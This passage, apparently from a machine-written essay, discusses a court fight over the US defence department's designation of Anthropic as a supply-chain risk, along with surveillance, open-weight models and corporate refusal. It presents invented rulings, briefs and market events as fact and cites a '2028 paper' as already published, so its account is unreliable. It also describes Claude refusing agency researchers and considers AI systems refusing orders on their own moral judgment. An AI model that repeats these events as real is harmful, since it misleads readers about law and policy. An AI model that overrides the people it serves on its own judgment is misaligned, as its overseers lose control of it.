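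The courts disagreed more about the facts than about the law. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Department had installed it. Lin concluded that only a lack of "trust" remained, and that the Department's own memo blamed this mainly on Anthropic's statements to the press. The majority in Washington thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could build restrictions into it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had discussed what seems to be the same incident, in which researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

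As a result, the wider boycott is void, but the Department can still make its contractors remove Claude from work they do for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

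The Department hasn't softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits Lin described.

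Anthropic sued over its own rights to speak and to receive a fair hearing, so neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans. Lin stressed that the Department could choose any supplier it liked. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Department could still buy the same data and analyse it with another company's model.

### Open-weight models and refusal

Patel thinks refusals like Anthropic's will soon make no practical difference. He guesses that the best models of early 2027, without their safeguards, might be able to enable mass surveillance, and that open-weight models will match them by late 2027 or 2028. A government could then run an open-weight model on its own chips without any company's permission.

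For simple monitoring, he is too cautious, because the model in the calculation above has been free to download since 2024. A company's refusal matters more for work that needs a frontier model, such as inferring a group's plans from scattered records. It might delay the government until open-weight models catch up, but only if every company with a frontier model refuses. OpenAI signed an agreement on the day of the deadline.

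Companies could also refuse to supply the chips. By the earlier estimate, having AI look at every American camera every 10 seconds would take about 670,000 H100s, and the government would probably have to rent most of them from large cloud companies. But these companies want government contracts and permits for new power stations, and Patel says a president could use both to put pressure on them. An agency that needed only 320 chips could also buy its own.

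A refusal can still help in ways that Patel's argument about open-weight models leaves out, such as drawing attention to what the government is asking for. Barak observes that Anthropic's earlier defence contract attracted relatively little notice, and he welcomes the publicity that came with OpenAI's. Patel himself praises Anthropic for helping to establish a norm against using AI this way. But norms work slowly and only influence people who care about them.

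### What restrained the government

Anthropic kept to its terms and lost military business as a result, but the Department still had AI. It even went on using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. The D.C. Circuit's ruling will probably make other companies less willing to refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with the government's plans.

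The ruling also affects the restraint Amodei cares about most, which is that people sometimes refuse orders. Patel points to the East German border guards who didn't shoot in 1989, and suggests that AI systems will need their own moral sense if they replace such people. But the judges in Washington accepted that a model which might refuse during an operation is a security risk. That is sensible from a commander's point of view, but it also gives a democracy's military a legal reason to prefer AI that never refuses, as a dictator would.

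The courts protected Anthropic better than they protected the public's data. Lin's injunction stopped the government from cutting the company off from every federal agency and military contractor, a move that might have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Congress did little beyond receiving letters about the designation. It could restrict what agencies do with the data they buy, and it has acted on surveillance before. In 2015, two years after Snowden's leak, it ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, shortly after an appeals court found the programme unlawful. But the programme had already run for years, and neither Congress nor voters can respond to surveillance they don't know about.

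The norm against spying on Americans held, at least in public. The Department never claimed a right to conduct mass surveillance, and OpenAI thought it worth getting the Department's promise not to. About fifteen outside groups filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington, including 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google, while the docket lists only one for the Department. Patel worries that a government can claim to respect the norm while running a surveillance programme under another name.

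This record gives some support to people who would rather see a democracy lead in AI. Anthropic defied the military, explained why in public, won in one court, and sold its shares on the stock market at a valuation of almost $2 trillion while the Department was still calling it a risk. It's hard to imagine a Chinese company defying the People's Liberation Army in the same way.

But that protection came from judges, newspapers and a company willing to lose a customer rather than from more chips, and they would be just as useful if China had twice as much compute. A lead in chips makes these checks more important, because it removes the practical limits that would otherwise slow an American government that wanted to monitor its own citizens. Amodei's January essay calls for firm limits on how democracies use AI, but Anthropic's 2028 paper argues for a lead without recommending any such limits.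 An obvious one would be a law requiring agencies to get a warrant before searching purchased data about Americans, since it would apply to every supplier and to open-weight models.
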